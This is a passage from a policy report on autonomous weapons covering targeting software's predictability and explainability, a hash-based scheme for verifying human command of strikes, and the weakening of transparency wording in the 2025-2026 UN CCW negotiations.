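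According to Marijan, he also gives predictability two meanings. A system is technically predictable if it performs as it did in testing or on its training data, and operationally predictable if its users can anticipate what it will do. If a munition misidentifies 1 vehicle in 100 in every batch of tests, engineers can forecast its error rate very well, but the crew still cannot tell which vehicle it will misidentify.

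*Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) defines predictability as the degree to which one can say what a system will do. This includes wrong outcomes as well as right ones, so a predictable weapon is not necessarily a good one. For example, a munition that attacks every bus it meets in snow is highly predictable, and a commander who knows this can keep it on the ground when it snows.

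Spazian and colleagues add that predictability and understandability both depend on who is using the system and where, so neither is fixed or universally measurable. A rule requiring a weapon to be "predictable" should therefore specify to whom and in what surroundings.

### Predictable without an explanation, and the reverse

Suppose a neural network, software that learns from examples, identifies army lorries on a desert road and makes three mistakes in 3,000 trials. Nobody can explain how it recognises a lorry, but a commander can predict fairly well what it will do on that road in the same weather.

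Suppose another munition follows a single written rule, to attack the first vehicle longer than eight metres that enters its area. Every attack it makes is easy to explain, but nobody can predict whether it will hit a tank transporter or a bus, because that depends on which arrives first.

The desert network is probably the better of the two for a soldier about to launch a weapon. Wood, a philosopher who writes on military AI, argues that explanations help designers and troubleshooters more than the people who deploy a system. Soldiers need to know when it will and won't work. He also worries that an explainable system may seem less likely to make mistakes than it is. Marijan quotes an Israeli colonel who took a similar view of an AI system he was using: "I'm satisfied with traceability, not explainability."

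But if nobody can explain good trial results, it is hard to know whether they will hold in other conditions. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, warns that a weapon's success in telling civilians from combatants may then be "more luck than judgement". Perhaps every lorry in the desert trials had a canvas cover, and the network learned to look for canvas. The weapon would then do well in every trial but attack a farmer's canvas-covered trailer once deployed.

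Lawyers have not settled how much explanation the law requires. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) raises the question of whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome. Article 36's *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* proposes a legal requirement that would rule out some kinds of system and give weapons reviewers something to check. If states read it strictly, such a rule could exclude most software that recognises objects in images.

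Buchan's approach is more flexible. If the technical experts cannot satisfy the reviewers that a system is explainable, predictable and secure, the reviewers may have to limit it to defence or to stable surroundings, or require direct human control throughout. If none of these limits is adequate, they should reject the weapon. This seems the better rule because it lets an army use the desert network on the desert road but not in the next valley, although the army must enforce the limits.

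### What explanation methods can do

Engineers have several ways to study a network whose workings they cannot read directly. One is to build a *surrogate model*. They run many images through the network, record its answers, and train a much simpler model, such as a short decision tree, to reproduce them. People can read the tree's rules, which might classify a vehicle as a lorry if it is long, has a gap behind the cab and has no row of windows.

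The tree only approximates the network, and it can be wrong in the cases that matter most. Suppose engineers test both models on 1,000 images, 20 of which show buses in snow. The network classifies those 20 buses as lorries, the tree classifies them as buses, and the two agree on the other 980 images. The tree matches the network 98% of the time, but anyone relying on it would conclude that the weapon is safe around buses in snow. Marijan reports that some scholars say such methods provide an "ersatz understanding".

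In *mechanistic interpretability*, which is more ambitious, researchers try to work out what the network's components do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that these methods are not yet mature enough to provide conclusive evidence that AI experts would universally accept. The paper contrasts this with older arms control, in which inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently. A government therefore could not use today's methods to convince a suspicious rival that its software is safe, although engineers can use them to look for faults.

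An explanation that arrives after a strike, like a log, gives nobody control over that strike. If an army launches 20 munitions at once and the first hits a bus, engineers may need a week to find the cause, while the other 19 reach their targets within minutes. The explanation can improve control over later launches only if someone acts on it by repairing the software or tightening the weather limits. An operator can use a reason displayed before the strike, provided there is time to read it and a working link to call off the attack.

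### Why inspectors cannot just read the software

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether states obey a rule on human control, because the same drone can attack under remote control or by itself, and the difference may be a software setting. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, written with Jürgen Altmann, reports the common objections that states would never allow inspectors to see the code and that even well-documented software is hard to interpret, let alone deliberately obscured code. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, adds that an army could load a different version as soon as the inspectors left. A US government commission on AI called arms control for such weapons "currently technically unverifiable".

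In 2013, the physicists Gubrud and Altmann proposed a way to check compliance without having to prove that a weapon lacks an autonomous mode. Inspectors would check after a particular attack that a person had commanded it. The proposal, written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, assumes a treaty that requires a human to select each target, with exceptions for some defences against incoming missiles and shells.

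The scheme relies on a *hash function*, a procedure that turns a file of any size into a short code called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but the slightest change to the file gives a completely different one. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, although the two words differ by a single bit. Hash functions like this are also designed to make it infeasible to work back from the hash to the file. A state can therefore hand over the hash of a secret video today without revealing the video, and prove next year that it has not altered the video.

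### The Gubrud-Altmann scheme step by step

As Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, describe it, the scheme would work roughly like this:

1. The operator and the commander each have an identity code, perhaps on a physical key, and the weapon does not work without the codes.
2. The control console records what the operator sees, the commands it receives, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls.
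3. When the operator orders an attack, the console saves the stretch of data leading up to and including the selection of the target and the order. The state keeps this record.
4. A device called a *glass box* stores the hash of the record and the time of the order. Together these form a "use of force identifier". The name "glass box" reflects the fact that its hardware and software are open for everyone to examine.
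5. The console sends the identifier over the radio link to a second glass box on the weapon. This box also notes when the weapon fires and stores a hash of the weapon's own data.
6. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically, check that the boxes work, and copy the identifiers.
7. If someone later questions an attack, the organisation asks the state for the record, computes its hash, and compares the result with the stored one.

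Suppose the console's box records an order at 14:03:07. That order could have caused a shot that the weapon's box records at 14:03:09, but not one at 14:03:05. The identifier in the weapon's box also shows that the weapon and the console were in contact.

The organisation's database would contain only hashes and times, so a spy who stole it would learn little. In the 2024 version, Altmann expects the organisation to wait until a record no longer matters to the fighting, possibly for months but probably not much more than a year.

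### What the records can and cannot prove

If the hashes match, the state has produced the same record that its console sealed at the time, and if the timestamps are in the right order, the command came before the shot. These checks would expose a government that edited its video after a scandal and help an innocent one answer a false accusation.

A hash does not show that a record was true when the console sealed it. If an army feeds a staged video into the console, the glass box seals it just as it would a genuine recording. Gubrud and Altmann accept that proving a command came from a particular person is difficult, and claim only that the evidence trail would be hard to forge. Altmann says researchers still need to study cheating systematically.

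A matching record also does not prove that the operator exercised judgement. An officer who approves a target every five seconds would still produce identifiers that all match. But the record would contain what the officer saw and for how long, so inspectors who opened it could see how quickly the officer approved each target. Whether that breaks the rule depends on whether the treaty specifies how much time and information the operator must have.

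A weapon without a glass box leaves no identifier. Gubrud and Altmann would require states to register every remotely operated weapon, and a missing identifier would then count against a state if investigators could trace the weapon to it. Altmann considers the extra cost negligible compared with that of developing and maintaining the weapons. That is plausible for large drones but less so for cheap disposable ones. Russia and Ukraine have built more than a million of these, and inspectors could not visit them all. Putting the boxes in the control stations would be more practical.

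Disposable drones also destroy the second box when they explode. Altmann proposes that these drones send their data to the control station just before the attack, so that the station can compute and store both hashes. Jamming is most likely to cut the link at this point. A missing final transmission could therefore mean either that the drone chose its own target or that the enemy jammed the link after a person had chosen the target.

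If a treaty instead allowed autonomous weapons within limits on area, time and targets, humans would not select each target, so there would be no such decision to record. But an army could seal the launch order, the limits and the software version in the same way. Such records are short and often follow a standard form, so an enemy might guess the contents, compute the hash of each guess and look for a match. The army can prevent this by adding a long random number to the record before hashing it.

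### Later proposals

Checks that depend on an accusation may not work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention lets one state demand a "challenge inspection" of another, but that no state has ever done so. Gubrud and Altmann suggested in 2014 that inspectors might also open some records at random, which requires no accusation.

Random checks are good at detecting habits and poor at detecting rare violations. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 attacks, 50 of them without a human command, and inspectors open 60 records. If each check reveals any violation, the chance of finding at least one is about

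1 − (1 − 50/1,000)⁶⁰ ≈ 95%.

If only 5 of the 1,000 attacks broke the rule, the chance falls to about 26%.

Altmann also lists signs that could help inspectors decide where to look, such as reactions too fast for a person, or a swarm that splits into more groups than the available operators could control. He proposes adding information exchanges about remotely controlled weapons, visits to bases and observation of manoeuvres. He suggests that states could start without a treaty by leaving their hashes with a trusted intermediary, who could later confirm that a recording is authentic.

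*Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) relies more on evidence that investigators can collect without the state's help. If a recovered drone has no means of receiving commands, that strongly suggests it operated autonomously. A specialised AI chip is weaker evidence, because the software may only help a human pilot. Kallenborn treats the absence of such a chip as strong evidence against autonomy, but this inference holds only for weapons that need heavy computing. A munition that homes in on radar signals can select its target without an AI chip.

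Forensic work also has limits. Military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and a large swarm that seems to act by itself may only be following a pre-programmed GPS route. Wreckage can still give inspectors a reason to ask for a sealed record, which they can use to answer questions they could not resolve from the wreckage alone.

Newer cryptography could let a state reveal even less. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes *zero-knowledge proofs*, which show that hidden data obey a rule without disclosing the data. The paper is about warheads, but an army might use the same method to prove that a sealed launch order covered less than four square kilometres without saying where. The paper also suggests that rivals who distrust each other's hash functions can use both in parallel, which keeps the seal sound as long as one of them is secure. None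 of this solves the problem of false data, because a state could forge a launch order and then produce a valid zero-knowledge proof about it.

States have not adopted any of these schemes, and Altmann considers a lack of political will the main obstacle. AMC Insights (2026) finds that the most durable verification regimes arose when adversaries could lose everything if the other side cheated and had no other way to detect it. A few hidden autonomous drones are a much smaller danger than hidden nuclear missiles, so states may see less reason to accept inspectors.

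Rules can work without verification. Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, which have no compliance measures. The ban on biological weapons also lacks formal verification, but states have notoriously violated it. Autonomous drones could be far more useful in war than blinding lasers, so states would have more reason to break an unverified ban on them.

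### The case for secrecy

Armies have good reasons to keep some of this information secret. A launch order may reveal that an informant said where the lorries would be. A series of strike videos shows an enemy how crews search a road and how long they wait. If an army publishes that its munition fails in snow, the enemy will move supplies when it snows. Marijan warns that openness about how a system works can also help attackers poison its data or interfere with it. Buchan gives the example of an enemy who alters the appearance of a school bus so that the software classifies it as a military transport. This is easier for someone who knows which features the software uses to identify targets. Companies also want to protect their code and training data from competitors.

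These are strong arguments against publication, but they do not justify keeping information from everyone. Operators, commanders, legal reviewers and military investigators can get the information they need without public disclosure because they work inside the system that protects it. When a company withholds test failures from the army's own lawyers, it is protecting its contract rather than national security. Judges, members of parliament and outside investigators could see classified records in closed sessions if the law gave them access.

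Other states are harder to satisfy. The sealed records help because a state can commit to a record now and reveal it later. The delay protects tactics that soon go out of date, but not weaknesses in recognition software that the army is still using when the record is revealed. Gubrud and Altmann would let the state reveal only selected details to an inquiry. The console would have to hash the video, the commands and the identities separately, because inspectors can check a hash only if they have all the data that went into it. The state could then hand over the commands and keep the video sealed.

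The public and the victims' families cannot rely on confidential channels, because they would not see the findings. But much of the information they need is not very sensitive. Without publishing any code, an army can say that it carried out a strike, how many civilians died, whether it had reviewed the weapon and what the inquiry concluded. Some details would still have to stay secret, so a family might learn that the software made a mistake but not why.

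### How much states publish about their reviews

Buchan reports that states often classify their weapons reviews or otherwise keep them confidential, which makes outsiders doubt that the reviews are rigorous or take place at all. Even states that conduct reviews properly face this doubt. There seems to be no count of states that routinely publish completed reviews.

More is known about procedures. In 2006 only nine states had confirmed to the ICRC that they had a national mechanism for reviewing weapons. Jevglevskaja, in *International Law and Weapons Review*, later found at least 20 states that had one or officially said they did, while Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 are known to conduct reviews. Either figure is small compared with the more than 170 states that are required to review weapons under Additional Protocol I.

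Even fewer states have publicly described their review procedures. The *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) contains accounts from nine countries: the United States, New Zealand and seven in Europe, including Germany and the United Kingdom. Denmark released its regulation on reviews in 2018, and Australia issued a guide in 2024. In total, at least 11 states have done so, 10 of them parties to the Protocol. Israel presented its approach at the Geneva talks in 2016.

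France has recommended that states exchange information on their procedures and define best practices together, and Australia has convened several meetings where government experts described their national practice. Outsiders can use a published procedure to ask useful questions, such as whether a software update triggers a new review, but they cannot learn from it whether a particular munition passed review or was tested in snow.

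## The three requirements in the United Nations talks

No treaty requires states to publish anything about their weapons reviews. The UN talks in Geneva could have led to such a duty. Diplomats there have been drafting wording on control, responsibility and transparency since 2018. The text they adopted in September 2026 still covers human control and responsibility but omits most of an earlier draft's wording on transparency.

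### Four texts and their verbs

The CCW's parties endorsed eleven short guiding principles on autonomous weapons in 2019, according to Digital Watch. By 18 December 2025, the Group of Governmental Experts had a much fuller draft. It was one of several "rolling texts" that the group's Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised between sessions. GGE on LAWS presented the draft as a provisional consensus, with no part final until the whole text was final.

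A draft report with a new version of the text followed on 7 July 2026. According to the document list of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, delegates received a revision on 3 September, the day before their last session was due to end. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the main paragraphs of the July draft. So does Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement Bonnie Docherty delivered to the talks on 1 September.

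The group then adopted its final report. EJIL: Talk! quotes the paragraph that characterises the weapons. In den Bosch summarised the rest for delegates a week later. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript, contains his summary and their reactions. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists the main deletions.

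The strength of each text's requirements depends largely on its verbs. "Must" expresses a duty, and "should" makes a recommendation. "Is needed" falls between the two, because it describes something as necessary without naming anyone who has to provide it.

| | Guiding principles, 2019 | Draft of December 2025 | Draft report of July 2026 | Adopted report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Human-machine interaction *should* ensure that use complies with the law | Context-appropriate human judgement and control *is needed*. States *should* ensure it through five measures | A *requirement* for human judgement and control, with four measures, according to the ICRC | A *requirement* of control and human judgment, according to the chair. Some measures are missing, according to France and Panama |
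| Responsibility | Human responsibility *must* be retained, and accountability *must* be ensured | States and individuals *remain* responsible. States *must* ensure individual accountability and a way to investigate incidents, and *should* provide training | Measures to *promote* accountability, according to Human Rights Watch | Measures on responsibility and accountability, according to the chair. Their practical implementation is missing, according to France |
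| Transparency | Nothing on access to information | States *should* ensure that crews understand the weapon. Nothing on predictability, reliability, traceability or explainability | *Requirements* of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, according to the ICRC | All four terms deleted, according to Human Rights Watch. A *requirement* that people can understand the weapon's use and effects, according to the chair |

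The ICRC and the chair both speak of a "requirement" of control, which could stand for either "must" or "is needed". "Is needed" seems more likely, because Türkiye listed paragraphs that use "must" on the last day of the talks and did not include the one on control, according to a UN transcript. However, Türkiye said that its list was not complete. None of the four texts is binding, so even "must" creates no new duty unless states later turn the wording into law.

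### Human control

The 2019 principles call for "human-machine interaction", which may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, but do not set human control as a standard. The word "control" appears only in a principle about accountability, in the phrase "chain of human command and control". An army could argue that thorough testing and a decision to launch were enough interaction.

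By mid-2025 the chair had introduced the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, which covers that summer's consultations, records that he asked delegates whether the phrase means that people can sometimes exercise control indirectly, before the weapon selects a target. This question is central for autonomous weapons because, if control before launch did not count, people could exercise control only by stopping the weapon in flight.

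The December draft answered with five measures that states should take:

- They should operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethical considerations.
- They should make sure that the people responsible can anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
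- They should prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, for example by learning during the mission.
- They should be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or build in a mechanism that makes it destroy or disable itself.
- They should confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

Most of these measures correspond to the limits that SIPRI and the ICRC recommended in 2020. If an army had followed all five, the munition that mistook a bus for a lorry would have been confined to a known stretch of road for a limited time, and someone would have had to consider the weather and the presence of buses beforehand. But the measures set no numerical limits and use "should" rather than "must".

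The July draft kept the first four measures and dropped the restriction to military objects. It also seems to have dropped the qualifier "context-appropriate", since neither the ICRC nor Human Rights Watch includes it when describing the paragraph. That would have made the text stricter, because a government could no longer cite the context to justify less control.

In the final week, the wording changed from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment", so that "human" describes only the judgement. The difference is small, but it matters because software can also control things, as an autopilot does. Docherty had asked delegates to link "human" to both words. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece said it preferred the original but could accept the change because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. Italy later described the adopted text as recognising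 judgement and control that people exercise "directly or indirectly". Control before launch can therefore count, which answers the chair's question of 2025.

Delegates described the measures left in the report differently. The chair said that the report specifies how people exercise control and which measures support it. The United States praised the same paragraphs as a critical advance. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control. France said the missing elements included limits on a system's ability to change its mission parameters. All of them could be right if the group kept some measures and cut others.

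Losing the limit on changing parameters would be serious. A commander can restrict a munition to four square kilometres and half an hour, but those limits are of little use if the software can extend them. Human Rights Watch also reports that the group removed references to design and development. The December draft had required states to take its prohibitions and measures into account at those stages. Engineers have to build control into the weapon, so a rule on control that applies only to use comes late.

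The UN text lost specific phrases on human control but kept the general requirement. Some coverage made the change sound larger. 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in a South Korean news magazine, says in its introduction that phrases on human control were missing from the text.

### Responsibility

Of the three requirements, responsibility has had the firmest wording from the start. The 2019 principles use "should" far more often than "must", but they use "must" twice for responsibility. Humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and states must ensure accountability through a responsible chain of human command and control.

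The December draft is more specific about who is responsible, naming states, parties to a conflict and individuals. It also gives states duties that the 2019 principles lack. States must take all appropriate steps to prevent and suppress violations of international law. They must also have "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate and report incidents that may have violated IHL, and to take appropriate action. The draft only recommends understandable interfaces, written guidance and training.

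The draft requires only an "internal" investigation, so an army can examine its own strikes without giving evidence to an outside body or telling families what it found. The draft also does not specify the type of investigation, so a state could choose a criminal one and never examine the software.

In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots welcomed the clause that keeps responsibility with humans and told delegates that chains of command and control "will and must always be human". The December draft makes this explicit in its section on responsibility but not in its section on control.

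These clauses seem to have come through the final week more intact than the rest. In den Bosch told delegates that the adopted report contains measures on responsibility and accountability. At least two of the paragraphs that Türkiye listed as using "must" probably belong to this part of the text, judging by their numbering. Agreement was easier here because the clauses mostly restate law that opponents of a treaty already accept. Holding somebody responsible in a particular case is harder, and France included the "practical implementation of accountability" among the subjects experts still have to discuss.

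### Transparency

The 2019 principles require states to determine whether a new weapon would be lawful, but not to disclose the result. Transparency in the December draft is mainly for an army's own people. Under it, states should test the weapon, including in realistic simulations, and train commanders and operators to understand what it can and cannot do. For transparency between states, the draft only encourages governments to exchange practices on weapons reviews voluntarily, as far as national security and commercial secrecy allow.

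The December draft does not cover whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, traceable or explainable. When the chair consulted observers online on 28 January, participants pointed out that several of these terms were missing, according to Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. In March, Stop Killer Robots argued that users cannot adequately understand a weapon's effects unless it has these four qualities. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that Belgium warned at the same session against a "consensus spree" in which paragraphs are deleted to reach agreement quickly.

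The critics succeeded at first, when the July draft required all four qualities in a single subparagraph on the weapon's operation and functioning. The draft also called for tests in "realistic and variable" environments, which might have exposed the munition's problem with snow. The report adopted about two months later contains none of the four terms, according to Human Rights Watch, and France said that it also lacks the technical characteristics of testing. By the chair's account, the report still requires that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of the weapon in different circumstances.

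The deletion matters more for some of these terms than for others. Predictability has a partial substitute, because the December and July drafts both prohibit the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects cannot be anticipated and limited as IHL requires. Judging from Türkiye's list, this prohibition was still in the text on the last day. An army that launches a munition with no idea what it will hit would break this rule whether or not the word "predictable" appears. The remaining requirement of understanding also partly covers reliability, since crews need to know when a weapon fails.

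Explainability would have been the hardest of the four for current software to meet. Traceability seems the greatest loss, because the text has no obvious substitute for it, it does not require anyone to understand a neural network, and the duty to investigate depends on it. It was also uncontroversial elsewhere, since both the Pentagon's 2020 principles and NATO's 2021 principles include it.

None of the four texts gives victims' families or the public a right to any information.

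### The last night of the talks

The group met formally for 30 days over three years, but some of the most important changes came at the end. On the last day, Friday 4 September, in den Bosch suspended the formal session and proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic practice of treating a meeting as if its deadline had not passed. Delegates reconvened in another room at 7:30 p.m. and finished in the early hours of Saturday, according to Human Rights Watch, although the report is officially dated 4 September.

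The Washington Post described what happened in an article published on 26 September. Its account rests on three people familiar with the negotiations and on documents that the newspaper had seen, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). The most detailed summary comes from China's state news agency Xinhua, by 谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*. It lists three deletions that American and Russian diplomats pushed through:

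- the requirement that systems operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way
- the requirement to take ethical considerations into account
- the review by humans, before a strike, of military targets that an AI system had identified

The changes took place in a closed meeting, without UN cameras or civil society observers. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as other delegations had, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the edits. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, reports that the revisions came in the final 15 hours. Consensus formally gives every state the same power to object, but a delegation of two or three people has to notice and understand a change before it can object.

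Media in several countries repeated the story, but they all relied on the Post, so their reports add no evidence. Two earlier accounts support much of it. Human Rights Watch reported on 7 September that Russia, the United States and other states had insisted on changes, and that the text had lost its references to ethics, predictability and reliability. Austria complained to delegates the week after the adoption that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone.

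The third deletion is harder to confirm and interpret. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) describes it as the removal of a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. A rule that a person must check every target before the strike would have banned autonomous weapons altogether. The December draft has no such rule, and the United States and Russia probably would not have let one get as far as July.

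The Post's sources may have meant the clause in the first December measure that calls for a human to assess legal obligations, "in particular with regard to the effects of the identification, selection and engagement functions". Docherty described a similar clause in the July draft. An officer could comply with it before launch, for example by asking whether buses use the road at that hour. If the group cut this clause, the loss is smaller than the headlines suggest but still substantial, because no other measure on the list expressly gave the legal assessment to a human.

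The Post also noted that several of the deleted provisions resemble the Pentagon's 2023 directive, which was under revision at the time. The United States probably objected to them because a government can amend or waive its own directive whenever it likes, whereas wording in a UN report may end up in a treaty. It is unlikely to have thought such provisions unworkable if its own armed forces had been following them.

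### Why Russia and the United States oppose new rules

Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that international law, including IHL, already applies fully to weapons that use AI. It saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions or prohibitions as a preventive step. It also argued that autonomous weapons have large advantages and can reduce the harm that IHL is meant to limit. Russia accepts that human control is important for obeying the law, but wants each state to choose the forms and methods of that control.

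The argument about advantages is similar to Arkin's and has some force against a complete ban. It is a much weaker reason for removing the requirements of predictability and reliability, because a weapon can spare civilians only if it does what its users expect.

The United States was more positive about the talks. It told the same meeting that the agreed characterisation and the paragraphs on control and human judgment were major advances, and that more time was needed on subjects such as how existing IHL applies to these weapons and when a modified weapon needs a new review. It did not mention traceability or explain why the four terms had been removed. It proposed a mandate of several years with more meetings, smaller groups of legal and technical specialists, and voluntary exchanges in which states would describe how they implement their obligations.

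The United States presented such exchanges as a form of transparency towards other states. They would provide a modest degree of it, covering a government's procedures but not its records of particular strikes.

Le Poidevin reported on 4 September that the United States had also made formal diplomatic approaches to at least six countries, asking them to support its view of the draft. One of the diplomats who described the approaches took them as a sign that the United States wanted a consensus. That is plausible, because the United States could have blocked the report without persuading anyone.

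Other governments share parts of this position. India warned against stigmatising new technologies or impeding legitimate research, and asked for time to continue deliberating. South Korea wanted all the major military states involved, so that any rules would be practical. Both feared that parallel talks elsewhere would produce competing sets of rules.

### Why other states want a treaty

Austria gave two main reasons for binding rules. The first is that armies are adopting the technology faster than diplomats are discussing it. The second is legal clarity. If each government interprets control in its own way, dozens of national standards could emerge, and two armies could use the same munition in very different ways while both claimed to respect IHL. Austria wants a protocol that separates acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones. It argued that another round of discussion without a mandate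 to negotiate would not settle what the group had failed to settle in its last week.

Support for negotiations grew quickly. In September 2025, Brazil read a statement on behalf of 42 states that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in support. Of these, 70 were parties to the CCW, about 55% of its 128 parties and still far from consensus.

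The supporters disagree on details. Switzerland wants a binding instrument but would accept one that combines binding and political commitments. South Africa asked for a clear mandate to negotiate and wants the talks to stay within the CCW. Panama doubted that the group was worth keeping without such a mandate, and suggested cutting its meetings to five days if it continued as before.

Treaty supporters also had to decide whether to accept the weakened report. On 1 September Docherty urged states to adopt the July draft or something stronger, and warned that anything less would undo their progress. Six days later, Human Rights Watch called the adopted text "significantly watered down" but still a sufficient foundation for negotiations. This change of tactics was reasonable, since negotiators could restore the deleted terms later, but only if the talks survived. It also meant that the states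 that made the cuts faced few consequences.

### What the ICRC wants to add

The ICRC was willing to start negotiations from the July draft, but it thinks a treaty that only restates IHL would be inadequate. Its August paper proposes two additions.

One requirement is a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It would cover weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording close to the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that bans those mines. It would also cover any weapon whose *target profile*, the set of signs the weapon treats as a target, represents a person. The ban would probably cover the quadcopters that reportedly attacked Russian soldiers in a Ukrainian field test. It would not cover a ship's gun that shoots down missiles or a munition that attacks tanks, even though tanks have people inside.

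The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of breaking IHL. The risk concerns civilians and also soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, who are no longer lawful targets. IHL also forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. Software would have to distinguish a soldier crawling towards a trench from one crawling because of an injury. The ICRC also expects that police and security forces would acquire these weapons. Under human rights law, they may use force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort, a judgement that a sensor can hardly make. Armed groups and criminals might acquire the weapons too.

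An opponent could reply that some battlefields contain only soldiers who are fighting, and that IHL already protects anyone who is not. The ICRC argues that an army can seldom be sure that only fighting soldiers will be present when the weapon strikes, which may be some time after launch.

The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to *military objectives by nature*, such as tanks, warships and military radars. These are nearly always lawful targets, whereas other objects become targets only because of how an army uses them, and can become civilian again. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers but returns to carrying civilians before the weapon strikes. This rule would also have ruled out an autonomous attack on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, even if an army column had refuelled there that morning. The December draft included a version of this restriction,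 and the ICRC objected when the July draft left it out.

The two additions would make human control easier to check, because it is easier for an inspector to find out what a weapon's target profile contains than how much an operator understood. They would not make up for missing records if a munition designed to attack only tanks hit a tractor by mistake.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

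Before the CCW's parties met for their five-yearly Review Conference in November, most governments had also expressed a view in New York. In 2025, 156 states voted in the General Assembly's disarmament committee for a resolution that asked the group to complete its elements with a view to future negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots. The United States and Russia have opposed several such resolutions, Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports. The resolutions are not binding, but the votes show that most states support more than the Geneva talks can agree on by consensus.

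During the conference, ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) called on states to act immediately to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Neither the 2019 principles nor the December draft contains that phrase. At the halfway point, the Stop Killer Robots campaign's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. That count uses a looser criterion than the count of 76 states that had called for negotiations based on the group's text.

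The parties nevertheless failed to agree to negotiate a binding protocol. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to American and Russian opposition. On 20 November the parties settled on a compromise. The expert group will keep drafting an instrument until 2028 and will recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

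The new mandate goes further than the previous one, which limited the group to formulating elements of an instrument. But if the group continues to decide by consensus, any party that opposes a treaty can block a recommendation to make the instrument binding.

The parties can get around this under Article 8 of the CCW, which requires the UN to convene a conference on a new protocol if a majority of them agree. Panama and Stop Killer Robots (2026) have both raised this option. A majority is 65 parties, and 70 had already called for negotiations by September. However, some of those 70 may not want to force a conference on the large military powers, and a majority cannot make Russia or the United States accept the resulting protocol.

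## How vague wording weakens the obligations

Even a binding protocol on autonomous weapons would change little if each government could decide for itself what the protocol required. Whether governments could do that would depend on the protocol's wording and on who has the power to interpret it.

### What makes an obligation enforceable

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes international agreements by three measures. *Obligation* is how firmly a rule binds states in law. *Precision* is how clearly it sets out what they must do. *Delegation* is how much authority states have given a third party, such as a court, to interpret the rule and settle disputes.

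Agreements can differ separately in how binding they are, how precise they are, and how much authority they give outside bodies. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is binding and quite precise, but it gives outside bodies almost no authority. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act, a set of promises between Cold War rivals, was moderately precise but explicitly not binding. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was binding, but most of its commitments were very general.

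Lawyers also distinguish *rules* from *standards*. A speed limit of 50 miles per hour is a rule, because legislators decide in advance what speed is unacceptable. A ban on reckless driving is a standard, because a court decides afterwards whether the driver was reckless.

Standards such as the ban on reckless driving work well within countries because courts apply them in case after case, until drivers know roughly what counts as reckless. International courts are weaker and hear few cases. As Abbott and colleagues point out, states therefore usually interpret vague international norms themselves, including those meant to restrain them, and no legislature can overturn a self-serving interpretation. So vagueness does the most harm where states have delegated little authority to interpret and apply the rules, as with autonomous weapons.

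| Text | Is it binding? | How precise is it? | Who interprets it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final report of the UN expert group, 2026 | No | Low: it sets no maximum area or time | Each state |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Yes, within the department | Low on "appropriate" judgement, higher on testing and approval | The department, which can waive the senior review |
| Rule of proportionality in IHL | Yes | Low: "excessive" has no formula | Commanders first, and courts in the few cases that reach them |
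| Convention on Cluster Munitions | Yes, for its parties | High: it counts and weighs bomblets | Mostly the parties |

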